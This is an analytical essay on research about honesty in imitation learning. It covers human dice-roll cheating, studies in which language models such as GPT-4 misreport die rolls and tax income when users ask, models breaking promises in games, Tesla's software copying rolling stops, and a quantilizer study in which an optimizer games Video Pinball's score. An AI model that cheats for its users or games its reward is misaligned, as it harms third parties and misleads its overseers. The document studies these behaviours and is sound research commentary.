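Retractions don't reliably mark bad papers, because the notice is often published separately, years later, while copies of the original stay in circulation. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, gave three models without internet access the titles and abstracts of 161 high-profile retracted articles and asked whether each had been retracted. The models wrongly answered no 82% to 88% of the time. When they correctly answered yes, their stated reasons were often wrong.

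The models' correct answers were not just lucky guesses, because they wrongly called an article retracted only 28 times when Thelwall gave them the titles and abstracts of 34,070 sound ones. But the retracted articles were famous cases, and models would probably do worse on an obscure paper whose retraction nobody discussed. Even retraction notices may teach them little. *PLOS ONE* retracted a batch of articles that one group of editors had accepted, using nearly identical notices that cited "concerns about authorship, competing interests, and peer review". A model trained on those notices would learn that something was wrong with the articles but not what anybody had done.

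Language models have also given researchers a new way to p-hack. Suppose a political scientist has a model label 50,000 speeches as hostile or friendly and then tests whether hostility rose after an election. The labels vary slightly with the model and the wording of the instructions, so she can try several versions until the test is significant. *Prompt-Hacking* (2025) compares this to ordinary p-hacking and warns that researchers may do it without realizing. The usual defense against p-hacking is preregistration, in which researchers commit to a hypothesis and an analysis in advance. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) argues that preregistration doesn't work when a language model produces the data. In these cases a person still chooses the favorable result, and the published paper shows only that result.

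Developers may then train later models on the resulting papers. The news site The Debrief quotes Richardson as saying that "we have no clue what's going to end up in the literature" or what developers will use to train future systems.

Suppose a developer asks a model to analyze an experiment, and the p-value is 0.06. Published papers seldom describe what scientists do after getting such a result, so the model's training data would show it mostly in articles that condemn p-hacking. Recordings of scientists at their computers would probably show it more often, since more than half of the American psychologists admitted checking for significance before deciding whether to collect more data.

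## Dice-roll experiments with people and language models

Randomized-response surveys use private die rolls to protect people who confess to cheating, but economists also use them to tempt people to cheat. In the dice-roll task, a person rolls a die in private, reports the number and is paid according to it. No one can catch an individual liar, because anybody might roll a high number. But a fair die lands on each side about one time in six, so if a large group reports far too many high numbers, some of them almost certainly lied.

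Researchers studying Chicago's classrooms and England's emergency departments had to estimate what honest records would have looked like. In dice-roll experiments, researchers know in advance how often each number should appear if everyone reports honestly. They can also give much the same task to a language model and compare its honesty with people's.

### From high reports to a share of liars

The arithmetic is easiest with a coin. Suppose 1,000 people each flip a coin in private, and anyone who reports heads gets a dollar. About 500 should get heads, but 750 report it. If nobody lies in order to lose money, about 250 of the 500 people who got tails lied. In general,

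share of losers who lied = (share who reported a win − chance of a win) / (1 − chance of a win).

In this example, of the people who flipped tails, (0.75 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or 50%, lied. Only 25% of the whole group lied, because the people who flipped heads had no reason to. The 50% rate is the better guide to what an imitator of these people would do after flipping tails.

A die also allows people to lie a little. Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi (2008), in *Lies in Disguise*, describe the original experiment, which they ran with students in Zurich. A roll of 1 to 5 paid that many Swiss francs (a franc was worth about 80 cents), and a 6 paid nothing. The experimenters stayed out of the room and invited the students to roll several times to check that the die was fair, although only the first roll counted. A student who wanted to lie could therefore often report a number that really had come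 up. The 389 students who were doing the task for the first time made these reports:

| Payoff claimed, in francs | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of students | 6.4% | 7.2% | 11.6% | 12.6% | 27.2% | 35.0% |
| Share if all were honest | 16.7% | 16.7% | 16.7% | 16.7% | 16.7% | 16.7% |

Students claimed 4 or 5 francs 62% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from honest reports, so at least about 29% of them lied. The true share is higher if, for example, some students who rolled a 4 claimed 5, because those lies don't change the combined share of 4s and 5s.

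Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi also estimated how many students would be honest whatever they rolled. Students who reported a 6, which paid nothing, were presumably telling the truth. Honest students should roll a 6 about one time in six, so the share of honest students should be about six times the share who reported a 6, or 39%. This is a maximum, because a few of the students who reported a 6 might have lied if they had rolled a different number.

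An estimated 22% of students would have claimed 5 francs whatever they rolled. This figure is also a maximum. It comes from the excess of fives, which is 35% minus the 17% expected by chance, or 18%. One in six of the students who would always claim 5 francs really did roll a 5 and is missing from that excess, so the 18% is multiplied by 6/5. Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi thought that about another 20% were clearly partial liars, who claimed more than they had rolled but less than they could have. The last fifth or so didn't fit neatly into any of these groups.

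These estimates are rough. The 39% is based on 25 students who claimed nothing, so it has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points either way. When the experimenters removed the die and let 34 students choose a payment, five took less than the maximum, so a modest claim is not always a sign of conscience.

In a later experiment, described in Discover's *The Many Kinds of Dishonesty*, Spanish psychologists asked 172 volunteers to visit a website, roll a virtual die once and report the result. The volunteers didn't know that the psychologists had built the website and could see every roll. About 60% were less than fully honest, which is close to the Zurich estimate. Of these, some never rolled, some rolled and lied, and some kept rolling until they got a number they liked. In a training set containing only the reports, these results would look the same as honest ones.

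### Ninety studies, and then 565 experiments

*Preferences for Truth-telling* (Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, 2016, revised 2019) combined 90 studies that used the dice-roll task or a close variant, such as a private coin flip. In these studies, 44,390 people in 47 countries, including bankers and nuns, made 270,616 reports.

To compare studies with different payoffs, Abeler and colleagues put every report on a scale from −1 for the lowest payoff to +1 for the highest, with 0 for the payoff that honest people would get on average. For reports above that average, the formula is

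standardized report = (payoff claimed − average honest payoff) / (highest payoff − average honest payoff).

A group's reports should average about 0 if everyone is honest and 1 if everyone claims the maximum. Across the 90 studies, people took about a quarter of what they could have gained by lying. In a typical experiment with a top payment of $1, they took home an average of 62 cents, while honest people would have averaged about 50 cents. The Zurich students claimed an average of 3.52 francs, when they would have earned 2.50 if everyone had been honest and 5.00 if everyone had claimed the maximum. They took about 41% of the possible gain, so the original experiment found considerably more dishonesty than the average later study.

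Abeler and colleagues warn that researchers can't tell from these experiments how many people lied, or by how much, without further assumptions. For example, a group can take a quarter of the possible gain because a quarter of its members always claim the maximum or because a larger number exaggerate a little.

*The Truth About Lies*, by Gerlach, Teodorescu and Hertwig, compares ways of measuring dishonesty across 565 experiments with 44,050 choices. The experiments used four tasks. Two were die rolls and coin flips. In the "matrix task", people solve number puzzles and report how many they got right. In the "sender–receiver game", one player can mislead another about which of two options pays better. About the same percentage of people lied about puzzles as about dice, but those who lied about dice exaggerated considerably more, perhaps because a rolled 6 is less suspicious than a perfect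 score on a hard test.

### What changes the rate

In dice-roll experiments, the size of the reward matters less than one might expect. Abeler and colleagues found that people still gave up most of the possible gain when the stakes were 500 times higher. Gerlach and colleagues found that dishonesty varied with reward size, but they covered more kinds of task, and earlier studies that showed people lying more for more money had used sender–receiver games.

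People lie more readily when a lie is easier to hide. In one of Abeler and colleagues' own experiments, people drew from an urn and reported whether they had won. When the chance of winning rose from 10% to 60%, the share of losers who claimed a win rose by almost 30 percentage points. The only difference was that a claim of winning had become more believable. People also exaggerated less when they drew on a computer that recorded the result, even though the experimenters couldn't link it to their names. Abeler and colleagues conclude that people want both to be honest and to look honest.

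Practice seems to weaken both motives. Among 111 students in Zurich who took part at least twice, the share who claimed 4 or 5 francs rose from 52% to 77%. The estimated share who would always claim the maximum reached 42%. Such estimates are fragile, though. With the same data, one method put the share of honest students at no more than 27% and another at no less than 35%. Across the larger set of studies, people still passed up most of the money they could have gained by lying, even after as many as 50 reports, so practice doesn't make everyone lie. But people who record demonstrations for AI training have often done the task many times before, so results from first-time participants may overstate their honesty.

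It is less clear whether people lie less when their lies harm someone else. Gerlach and colleagues found that harm to others affected the rate of lying, but Abeler and colleagues found, in almost a dozen studies, that people behaved very similarly when the money came from another participant. *Collaborative Dishonesty*, which combines 87,771 decisions from experiments in which people could lie together, found more lying when nobody outside the group was harmed, and in groups with more men and younger members. Group members' behavior was correlated when they made repeated decisions, which may partly explain why cheating in Atlanta clustered in certain schools.

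With so many influences, an overall average may not mean much. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, objected to part of Gerlach and colleagues' analysis, arguing that even simple coin-flip studies differ too much to combine. Gerlach and colleagues themselves found substantial evidence of publication bias. In the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Meta-Analysis on the Psychology of Lying*, Hertwig said that anyone estimating how likely people are to be dishonest has to consider the situations and temptations they face.

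### Cheating outside the laboratory

People's reports in the dice-roll task predict some of what they do elsewhere. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) cites studies that link behaviour in the task to dodging fares on public transport, misconduct at school and deceptive sales practices. Abeler and colleagues also describe the correlation with cheating outside the laboratory as good.

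This kind of correlation helps predict who is more likely to cheat, but not how often people will. In Zurich, 29% of students lied on a single roll, while teachers cheated on any one section of a test in only 1–2% of Chicago classrooms. The students risked nothing, while the teachers could have lost their jobs. Gerlach and colleagues also found more dishonesty in laboratories than in field studies. But Wells Fargo employees said they cheated because managers pressed them to meet sales targets, and the Zurich students faced no such pressure. A dice-roll experiment could therefore overestimate cheating in some workplaces and underestimate it in others.

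### Letting a machine report the roll

Köbis and colleagues used the task to study what happens when people can have a machine report for them. Participants in the United States saw ten die rolls on a screen and earned one cent for each point reported, up to 60 cents. Some reported the rolls themselves, and others gave instructions to a simple program in one of three ways. In two experiments with 597 and 801 people, honesty fell as the instructions became vaguer:

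| Who reported the rolls | What counted as honest | Honest participants |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | All ten reports were correct | 95% |
| A program following the participant's rules | A rule to report every number correctly | about 75% |
| A program trained on data the participant chose | Choosing the honest one of three data sets | about 50% |
| A program with a goal the participant set | Turning a dial all the way to "maximize accuracy" | about 15% |

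Köbis and colleagues argue that people feel less guilty if they can get a machine to cheat without telling it how. Turning a dial toward "maximize profit" lets a person leave the details to the program, whereas the lie is hard to miss when writing a rule such as "if the roll is 1, report 6".

Part of the fall in honesty probably comes from how it was measured. The dial had seven settings and only one was honest, so a person who turned it at random would count as honest 14% of the time. But people weren't turning it at random. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior* reports that between a third and a half of those who cheated chose the most dishonest setting, while random choice among the six dishonest settings would give one in six.

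The 95% also doesn't measure human honesty in general, because the participants saw the rolls on the experimenters' screen and could assume that someone had a record of them. Most of the Spanish volunteers, who thought their rolls were private, were not fully honest.

Some participants chose the data used to train a program. The data came from an earlier group of people who had done the dice-roll task for money, and the program copied how far their reports differed from their rolls. About half of the participants who had to choose picked one of the two data sets that contained cheating. Such a program can imitate its examples accurately and still cheat more often than the average person, because whoever selected the examples preferred the profitable ones.

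### Dishonest requests to people and to GPT-4

Köbis and colleagues then asked 390 people to write instructions in ordinary English telling a person or a machine how to report their rolls. About a quarter asked for some cheating, and they did not ask machines to cheat noticeably more than they asked people to. The researchers gave the instructions to 975 other people and to GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI. The 975 people could earn five cents for each report that matched what the writer wanted, so refusing to cheat cost them money.

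People and GPT-4 both followed honest instructions more than 96% of the time. When the writer of the instructions wanted a 6 reported every time, people complied in 42% of cases and GPT-4 in 93%. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 98% of the 55 fully dishonest instructions that participants had written for machines, and Llama 3.3 complied with 79%.

The researchers repeated the experiment with a tax game. Participants earned money by sorting odd and even numbers, then had to declare it and pay 35% to the Red Cross. The agents' task was to declare the income. In their working paper, Köbis and colleagues give a fuller breakdown of what agents did when the instructions were to declare nothing:

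| Income the agent declared | People | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 35% | 35% |
| Some of it | 39% | 4% |
| None of it | 26% | 61% |

In the tax game, GPT-4 was completely honest exactly as often as people were, although the usual summary of this result is that machines are more willing than people to cheat for their users. When people cheated, they usually declared part of the income, while GPT-4 nearly always did what the user had asked.

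A warning in the instructions reduced cheating, but how much depended on its wording. Reminding the models that dishonesty violates "principles of fairness and integrity" did not stop most of them from cheating in most cases. The most effective warning was "You are not permitted to misreport die-roll outcomes under any circumstances". It worked best at the end of the user's request, where a dishonest user is unlikely to put it. GPT-4, the oldest of the four models, was the only one that became mostly honest after every version of the warning.

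### Newer models in other games

All four models are old by the standards of late 2026. Studies of newer models have mostly used other games, and how honest the models appear depends heavily on the set-up. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) told nine models what they had publicly promised to do in a game, then asked for their move. They broke the promise in 56.6% of cases on average, with rates ranging from 29.4% for Qwen3-30B to 68.2% for Gemini 3 Flash. But the prompt also told them to "make a strategic decision to maximize your outcome", which comes close to telling them to break the promise. In *Language-Action Decoupling* (2026), models playing traders made reports that could affect how much capital they received. They misreported in only 4 of 1,200 decisions, though it wasn't clear that lying would have benefited them.

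In *Think Before You Lie*, Google DeepMind researchers Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026) gave models realistic dilemmas in which telling the truth had a downside, and compared their answers with and without reasoning. Several families of models became more honest when they reasoned first. People, by contrast, tend to become less honest when they have time to think, according to earlier experiments that the paper cites. Rewording the question or sampling a new answer was also more likely to change a model's answer from dishonest to honest than the reverse.

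Models also differ from people in games that have little to do with lying. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) lists fifteen studies that compared the two in strategic games, and each found at least one difference. In one, GPT-3.5 divided money more fairly than people do. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026), eleven models repeatedly decided how much to contribute to a group. People usually start generously and then give less over time. The models resembled people at the start, but ten of them did not reproduce the decline.

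### Imitation or later training

These differences could be taken as evidence that later training, rather than imitation, determines how honest a model is. If GPT-4 had simply copied the people in the experiment, it would have complied with 42% of the fully dishonest requests, not 93%. Developers train models to follow instructions, which would explain the extra compliance.

Mild selection for obedience could produce the gap. If a model complied 42% of the time and its developers kept only the most obedient 45% of its responses, the result would comply 93% of the time (0.42 ÷ 0.45), as GPT-4 did. In the tax game, keeping the most obedient 43% would raise full compliance from 26% to 61%, which also matches GPT-4. But the same selection would remove every completely honest tax declaration, because those are the least obedient responses, and GPT-4 still made them 35% of the time. Training for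 obedience therefore can't be the whole explanation. Köbis and colleagues suggest that the tax game may have made the models more cautious because it involves a familiar moral rule. The models could have learned that caution in later training, or from the large amount of text that treats tax evasion as a crime.

Other evidence for later training is just as ambiguous. *Reasoning-Token Spikes Under Prompted Untruthful Responses in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models wrote longer reasoning when told to lie, and suggested that they may have been working against a trained disposition to be honest. But the models sometimes also checked that their chosen answer really was false, which adds words whatever their disposition. The clearest support comes from a different kind of task, technical evaluations. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, concluded that how much models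 cheat in them depends substantially on how developers trained the models, not just on how capable they are.

Models that behave differently from people could still be imitating them, because language models imitate *text*. Yuan and colleagues' result is a good example. People who think for longer about a tempting lie may talk themselves into it, but they rarely write those thoughts down. Most written deliberation about honesty is in essays, advice columns and novels, where the writer often favors telling the truth. A model that faithfully imitated such text could become more honest as it reasoned, even without any later training. The dice-roll task poses another problem because hundreds of published studies have used it. A model's training data may therefore include a great deal about people who lie about their rolls and very little about people who honestly report a low one.

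Even if models lied about as often as people, that also wouldn't prove that they were imitating people. Lying could be more common in the text models learn from than in real life, and later training could then reduce it to roughly the human rate by accident.

Köbis and colleagues tested only finished models. A better test would give the same dishonest requests to one model before and after its later training. If compliance rose from 42% to 93%, later training would be responsible for the increase, but if it was already 93% before, the explanation would have to be in the pretraining text. This test would be hard to run because a model fresh from pretraining continues documents instead of following requests, so the researchers would have to present the die roll as part of a document. The model might lie at quite different rates in a psychology paper and in a story about gamblers.

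## Stop signs in the driving video that trains Tesla's cars

Researchers who compared GPT-4's honesty with that of people rolling dice couldn't say how honest the people in its training text had been. Tesla, which trains its cars' driving software on video of human drivers, is one of the few developers to have given a figure for rule-breaking in its own data. In 2023, one of its engineers said that only 0.5% of people come to a full stop at stop signs.

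A driver who makes a rolling stop slows down and looks but doesn't fully stop. This is a good example of accepted conduct that breaks the law. It isn't gaming, because the driver isn't trying to improve a number.

### A rolling stop written in code

Tesla's first cars to roll through stop signs on their own had not learned to do it from anyone. The company's Full Self-Driving (FSD) software steers, brakes and accelerates while a person supervises, and in October 2020 Tesla's engineers added a feature called "rolling stop". NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), which Tesla submitted to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, lists seven conditions for using it:

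- the driver had switched the feature on
- the car was approaching an all-way stop, where every road has a stop sign
- it was already moving at less than 5.6 mph
- it detected no relevant moving cars near the intersection
- it detected no relevant pedestrians or cyclists there
- visibility was good enough
- every road into the intersection had a speed limit of 30 mph or less.

If any condition failed, the car stopped completely.

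Tesla met the regulator twice in January 2022 and decided the day after the second meeting to recall 53,822 vehicles to disable the feature. Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries caused by the feature. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, wrote on Twitter that "there were no safety issues" (Insurance Journal, 2022).

Tesla could remove this behavior with a software update because engineers had written it as a separate function. A second recall, in February 2023, covered 362,758 cars. Fortune (2023) lists failing to stop completely among the regulator's complaints. Tesla had not yet moved its customers to software that imitates people, so neither recall is evidence that a car learned bad habits from human drivers.

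### From 300,000 lines of code to video

Musk demonstrated the new software in August 2023, in a live-streamed drive around Palo Alto with Ashok Elluswamy, who led the software team. According to Kothari (2023), in *Key Takeaways From Tesla CEO Elon Musk’s FSD V12 Test Drive*, Musk said that version 11 had contained more than 300,000 lines of C++ code, including explicit instructions for roundabouts. Version 12 had essentially none of this code. Tesla had instead trained a neural network on video from its customers' cars to mimic human drivers, which is behavioral cloning on a very large scale. Fortune (2025) reports that Tesla introduced the change for city driving in 2024 and completed the switch at the end of September that year.

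A network trained on video has to learn to stop at stop signs from examples rather than a written instruction, and Elluswamy's figure implied that there were very few good examples. Musk said Tesla had specially trained the system to stop because regulators insisted. Even after this training, the car slowed down at one intersection during the drive but crossed the painted line without stopping.

A developer can teach a rare behavior by changing the mix of examples. Suppose a million recordings show cars approaching stop signs, and the driver stops fully in 5,000 of them. To make full stops 95% of the examples, the developer could keep all 5,000 and only 263 of the others, but it would lose almost everything the discarded recordings contain about how people handle intersections. It could instead keep every recording and repeat each full stop about 3,800 times, but the network would still learn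 full stops from only 5,000 scenes.

### 0.5% of what?

Accounts of the drive differ on what Elluswamy was counting. In Kothari's version, 0.5% of people stop at stop signs. In Notebookcheck's *Elon Musk takes FSD Beta V12 on 45-minute rush hour demo*, Musk says that barely 5% of drivers stop completely, and his companion corrects him, saying that 0.5% do so at *all* stop signs.

The word "all" greatly affects how many full stops Tesla's data would contain. A driver with a 50% chance of stopping at each sign has a 0.4% chance of stopping at eight in a row. So if 0.5% of drivers stopped at every sign on a trip with eight of them, full stops could still make up about half the examples in the data. If Elluswamy meant 0.5% of approaches to a sign, full stops would make up one in 200.

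### What observers at the roadside counted

For *Compliance with Legal Regulations*, Feest sat in a parked car near three stop signs in Berkeley, California, in early 1967 and recorded what drivers did. When there was cross-traffic, 78% stopped fully. Of the drivers who met no cross-traffic, 15% stopped fully, about 4% never slowed down, and most of the rest slowed to a roll.

The Federal Highway Administration's *Motorist Compliance With Standard Traffic Control Devices* (1989) covers 31,212 vehicles at 142 sites. Of these, 67.6% did not stop completely. Most of those that did, 8,236 vehicles, were waiting for cross-traffic. Of the other 22,976 vehicles, only 1,866 stopped, or about 8%. *Stop sign behaviour causes concern* (2018), from Massey University in New Zealand, reports a contrast much like Feest's in more than 2,000 filmed approaches to one intersection.

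These are the shares of drivers who stopped fully in five places:

| Place | No cross-traffic | Cross-traffic | All drivers observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berkeley, 1967 | 15% | 78% | 34% |
| Quebec, 1979–1985 | 12–33% | 59–78% | – |
| Four US states, late 1980s | about 8% | – | 32% |
| Qatar, published 2017 | – | – | 25% |
| New Zealand, published 2018 | 17% | 68% | – |

All of these figures are far above 0.5%. Light traffic can't explain the gap, because 15% of Berkeley's drivers would have stopped even with no other cars around.

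### How a stop disappears from the count

Part of the gap may come from the definition of a stop. The police brochure that Feest used for his categories counts a halt of any length as a stop. In Quebec, the psychologist McKelvie required the car to stand still for two seconds, according to *Stop Sign Compliance*, a roundup of studies on an Arizona cycling-law website. *Strategy and safety at stop intersections in older adults* counts a speed of "approximately zero" as a stop and anything above 5 mph as no stop. Feest would have classed a car doing 6 mph as a rolling stop.

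An observer can hardly tell a stopped car from one creeping at half a mile an hour, but a car can measure its own speed. Tesla's recall report describes the programmed rolling stop as covering speeds from 0.1 mph up. If Tesla applied the same standard to its customers, it would have counted many cars as rolling that Feest would have recorded as stopped.

Drivers also stop in the wrong place. At one Michigan intersection, a raised lawn hides traffic coming from the right, and the best view is about 30 feet beyond the stop sign. On average, drivers there reached their lowest speed 29 feet beyond the sign. If Tesla counted only stops made before the line, it would classify drivers who stopped where they could see traffic as violators.

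The choice of intersections matters at least as much. In one American community, 82% of drivers stopped at a sign that residents considered appropriate and 37% at one they considered unnecessary, with no cross-traffic at either. The one roadside result close to Tesla's figure comes from residential intersections where the signs were meant to slow traffic. John Trinkaus, a business professor in New York, observed the same intersections for 17 years. According to Overdrive's *The improbable fruits of annoyance*, full stops fell from 37% to 1% and rolling stops from 34% to 2%, so by the end almost everyone was driving straight through. Teslas surely encounter many unnecessary signs, but it seems very unlikely that nearly all the signs they encounter are unnecessary.

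In Notebookcheck's version, 0.5% is the share of drivers who stop at every sign. This version therefore seems more plausible than Kothari's, unless Tesla's definition was extremely strict. The number is too ambiguous to use as the share of stop-sign examples in which a driver stopped.

The definition of a stop matters less for the network, which learns to reproduce speeds. A training example in which the car slows to 0.3 mph is almost the same as one in which it stops. But the definition determines whether a regulator will call the result a violation. A good imitator of Berkeley's drivers would usually stop when another car was crossing and roll when the road was clear, rather than stop at a random 34% of signs. The conditional rate of stopping therefore depends on how much of the situation one includes.

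The network might learn some patterns that would surprise its developers. In New Zealand, with no cross-traffic, 17% of drivers stopped with no car in front of them, but only 11% stopped behind a car that had failed to stop. Following a car that had stopped made no difference. In Berkeley, 21% of drivers with passengers stopped, compared with 10% of those who were alone. Tesla's engineers included neither factor in their list of seven conditions. A network could learn the effect of the car in front from ordinary road video, but probably not the effect of passengers, because outward-facing cameras don't show who is in the car.

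### Choosing which driving to copy

Tesla is selective about which customer driving it copies. Musk said during the 2023 drive that large amounts of mediocre data do not improve driving, and the company employs labelers to review and annotate clips. InsideEVs' *Tesla Autopilot Trainers Were Told To Ignore ‘No Turn On Red’ Signs* summarizes a Business Insider investigation based on interviews with 17 current and former labelers. Some said they were told to ignore signs that banned U-turns or right turns on red. *Tesla Autopilot staff allegedly told to ignore road rules when training system* (2024) quotes one former worker's explanation: "we want to train it to drive like a human would".

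In May 2026, Reuters published interviews with nine former labelers and a former Tesla engineer. The labelers had marked examples of good and bad driving and reported problems to engineers. Much of the video came from cars using FSD, so the labelers were often correcting the software's driving instead of choosing which people it should imitate. Five said the clips regularly showed speeding, which engineers and others above them treated as a low priority. One said cars often went 20 to 30 mph over the limit after Tesla introduced a more aggressive mode called "Mad Max". Tesla did not respond to Reuters' detailed questions, and Reuters had not seen the videos.

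If these accounts are right, Tesla specially trained its cars to stop at stop signs, where regulators had intervened, and worried much less about speeding, though human drivers very commonly break both rules. The cars' behavior in late 2026 roughly fits these accounts. In CleanTechnica's *What Tesla Full Self Driving v14 Still Can't Do* (2026), an owner says that version 14 stops for stop signs on a 30-mile trip, though one owner's impression can't establish whether the wheels stop completely. In October 2026 NHTSA began reviewing a petition about speeding by Tesla's robotaxis. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) covers an estimated 1,000 vehicles, and the regulator has yet to decide whether to investigate further. A car may also speed because its developer offers the option, as Tesla does with the "Mad Max" mode, whatever the car learned from video.

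### Red lights and wrong lanes

In October 2025, NHTSA opened a much larger investigation, *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025), which covers about 2.88 million Teslas. It started from 58 reported incidents, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries. Most of the incidents involved cars that drove through red lights or into lanes of oncoming traffic. The investigation was still active when Reuters reported on it in May 2026.

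The details of these incidents suggest that the cars made mistakes rather than copied human lawbreaking. Some of the cars seem to have stopped completely at a red light and then driven into the intersection while it was still red. Drivers who knowingly run a red light don't usually stop first, so these cars may have misread the signal or responded to the wrong one. Several incidents happened at the same intersection in Joppa, Maryland, where Tesla has since taken action. The wrong-way driving also looks more like a mistake than a habit learned from people, since hardly anyone does it on purpose. NHTSA is investigating how often these failures happen and whether drivers have time to intervene, which may not reveal what causes them.

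### A violation or a convention

Feest classed rolling through a stop sign as a "folk crime", an illegal act that the public doesn't regard as criminal. The police seemed to agree, since only 617 of the 22,158 citations for moving violations in Berkeley in 1966 were for stop signs. Feest thought one could argue that the "living law" permitted a rolling stop, whatever the written law required.

There are good arguments for leaving the convention alone. *The Difficulty with Stop Signs* (Fraser Valley News Network, 2020) quotes John Staddon, who objects that stop signs take drivers' eyes off the traffic and require them to stop even when they can see that nothing is coming. He prefers the British approach of using few stop signs. The Federal Highway Administration's study concluded that a high violation rate usually means that engineers have used a sign badly or that drivers don't understand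 it. By its observers' counts, 1.9% of drivers who failed to stop caused a conflict with another road user. (The study gives 1.3%, which is the share of all drivers observed.) Among those who stopped without having to wait for cross-traffic, 1.5% were involved in a conflict, and the difference is small enough to be chance.

Tesla itself acknowledged in its recall report that entering an all-way stop without halting may increase the risk of a collision. In *The Full Stop*, Kucy cites Alberta government statistics that rank failure to stop completely among the top contributors to crashes that injure or kill people. That category presumably includes drivers who never slowed down, who may account for much of the harm. Andrew Gilbey, who led the New Zealand research, fears that full stops will become steadily rarer as drivers copy each other's rolling stops. Trinkaus's intersections are an extreme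 example of such a decline.

Rolling through stop signs seems fairly harmless when human drivers slow down and look properly. But the evidence comes from people who chose when to roll, and it doesn't carry over to a car that has copied the rolling but sometimes fails to detect a cyclist. Tesla's *Article 39*, a page about European approval of FSD, argues that its software's path planning is "incompatible with traditional rules-based, deterministic regulations". But a regulator can check whether a car's wheels stopped much more easily than whether a neural network checked for traffic in both directions, which is a reason to hold the cars to the written law even where the police let people roll.

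## An exploit used by human pinball players and the programs trained on their play

Tesla's driving video is private, so nobody outside the company can check its engineer's figure of 0.5%. Recordings of people playing old Atari games are public. Carey used 380 of them, all of Video Pinball, in his 2019 study of quantilizers, which are programs that pick at random from the highest-scoring share of what people do. Video Pinball has a well-known exploit, and if the human players used it, programs trained on their games might learn it too.

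Kurin, Nowozin and colleagues (2017) set up a website where anyone could play in a browser, and the recordings for *The Atari Grand Challenge Dataset* came from there.

### A ball that never comes down

In Video Pinball, the player uses flippers to keep a ball in the air and scores when it hits bumpers and other targets. The player can also nudge the table to change the ball's path. A player with good timing can trap the ball between the bumpers at the upper right and keep it there indefinitely by nudging repeatedly, while the score climbs.

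It is debatable whether this is cheating. Atari tells players to nudge the ball, and warns only that too much nudging causes a "tilt", after which the ball scores nothing and the player loses any extra balls. Carey called the trap a clever solution and asked readers to suppose that the designer didn't want it. He then defined a true score that the programs never saw:

true score = game score − *λ* × time the ball spends between the bumpers

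The weight *λ* (lambda) represents how strongly the designer dislikes the trick. A short piece of code detected when the ball was in the trap.

The paper has two versions of this penalty. In the main text, a player loses *λ* for every moment in the trap. In a table and the appendix, the player loses *λ* times the *share* of the game spent there. Suppose one player traps the ball for one minute of a two-minute game and another for ten minutes of a twenty-minute game. Under the share version, both lose the same amount because each spent half the game in the trap, but under the per-moment version, the second player loses ten times as much. The share version never deducts more than *λ*, so a player who keeps the ball up long enough will earn more than the penalty takes away.

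### Adequate demonstrations

Jessica Taylor used the 1/*q* limit on single actions to limit the total harm a quantilizer can do, and Carey restated her result for programs that learn from demonstrations. He calls a set of demonstrations *k*-adequate if their average hidden loss (harm that the score leaves out) is at most *k*. In *When to use quantilization*, a blog post from the same year, he explains that a teacher may forget to mention some possible failures but should not leave out mistakes they often make.

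If the demonstrations are *k*-adequate, and hidden effects are never beneficial, then

quantilizer's average true score ≥ its average game score − *k*/*q*.

Each harmful way of playing becomes at most 1/*q* times as common, so the average loss can't grow by more than that factor either.

Suppose *λ* is 50,000 points under the share version, and people keep the ball trapped for an average of 2% of each game. Their average hidden loss is 1,000 points, so *k* is 1,000. A 0.1-quantilizer could lose up to 10,000 points on average, which corresponds to keeping the ball trapped 20% of the time. It would reach that limit if all the trapping happened in the top-scoring tenth of games, which is plausible because trapping the ball is a good way to score. Even then, quantilizing would be worthwhile if those games beat the average by more than 9,000 points. For a 0.01-quantilizer, the limit would be 100,000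 points, twice what a player could lose by keeping the ball trapped for the whole game, so the guarantee would be useless.

The guarantee also fails if hidden benefits can be unlimited. Some demonstrators might do a lot of good that the score ignores, which offsets the harm that others do. The average would look fine, but a quantilizer might keep only the harmful demonstrations. Carey worked out which kind of program has the best guarantee under different assumptions (an optimizer simply looks for the highest score):

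| Hidden effects an action can have | Program with the best guarantee |
|---|---|
| Unlimited harm, limited benefit | Quantilizer |
| Limited harm, unlimited benefit | Optimizer or pure imitator, depending on the numbers |
| Unlimited harm, unlimited benefit | Pure imitator |

He thought the last row was the right model for a fully general AI system, because its actions could have far-reaching consequences that nobody had scored.

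Even where the guarantee holds, *k* may be large. In a discussion of teachers paid for test scores under *When to use quantilization*, one participant pointed out that no one had yet given a reason to expect *k* to be small, since all the teachers might exploit the measure as much as they could. At a school like Parks in Atlanta, *k* would have been large even before anyone selected the top performers.

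### Results in three games

Carey tested the programs on pinball and two other games. For each game, he trained an imitator on all the human playthroughs and quantilizers on the highest-scoring ones. The optimizer learned by trial and error, without human examples. In pinball it trained on 50 million frames, or more than 230 hours at the game's normal speed.

| Game | True goal | Score the programs saw | What the optimizer did | Quantilizers compared with the imitator, on the true goal |
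|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | Reach the finish quickly | How far right the car was at each moment | Stayed on the right-hand hill and never finished | Somewhat worse |
| Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot | Stay up and move forward | Average forward lean | Leaned forward and fell over | Much better at *q* = 0.01, otherwise about the same |
| Video Pinball | Score highly without the trap | Game score | Trapped the ball | Somewhat worse |

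In all three games, the optimizer gamed the score and the quantilizers beat it on the true goal, though no theorem guaranteed this. But a designer who already has human demonstrations could just imitate them, and selecting the best demonstrations clearly improved on plain imitation only in Hopper. The abstract's claim that quantilization "outperforms baselines on these tasks" is therefore overstated.

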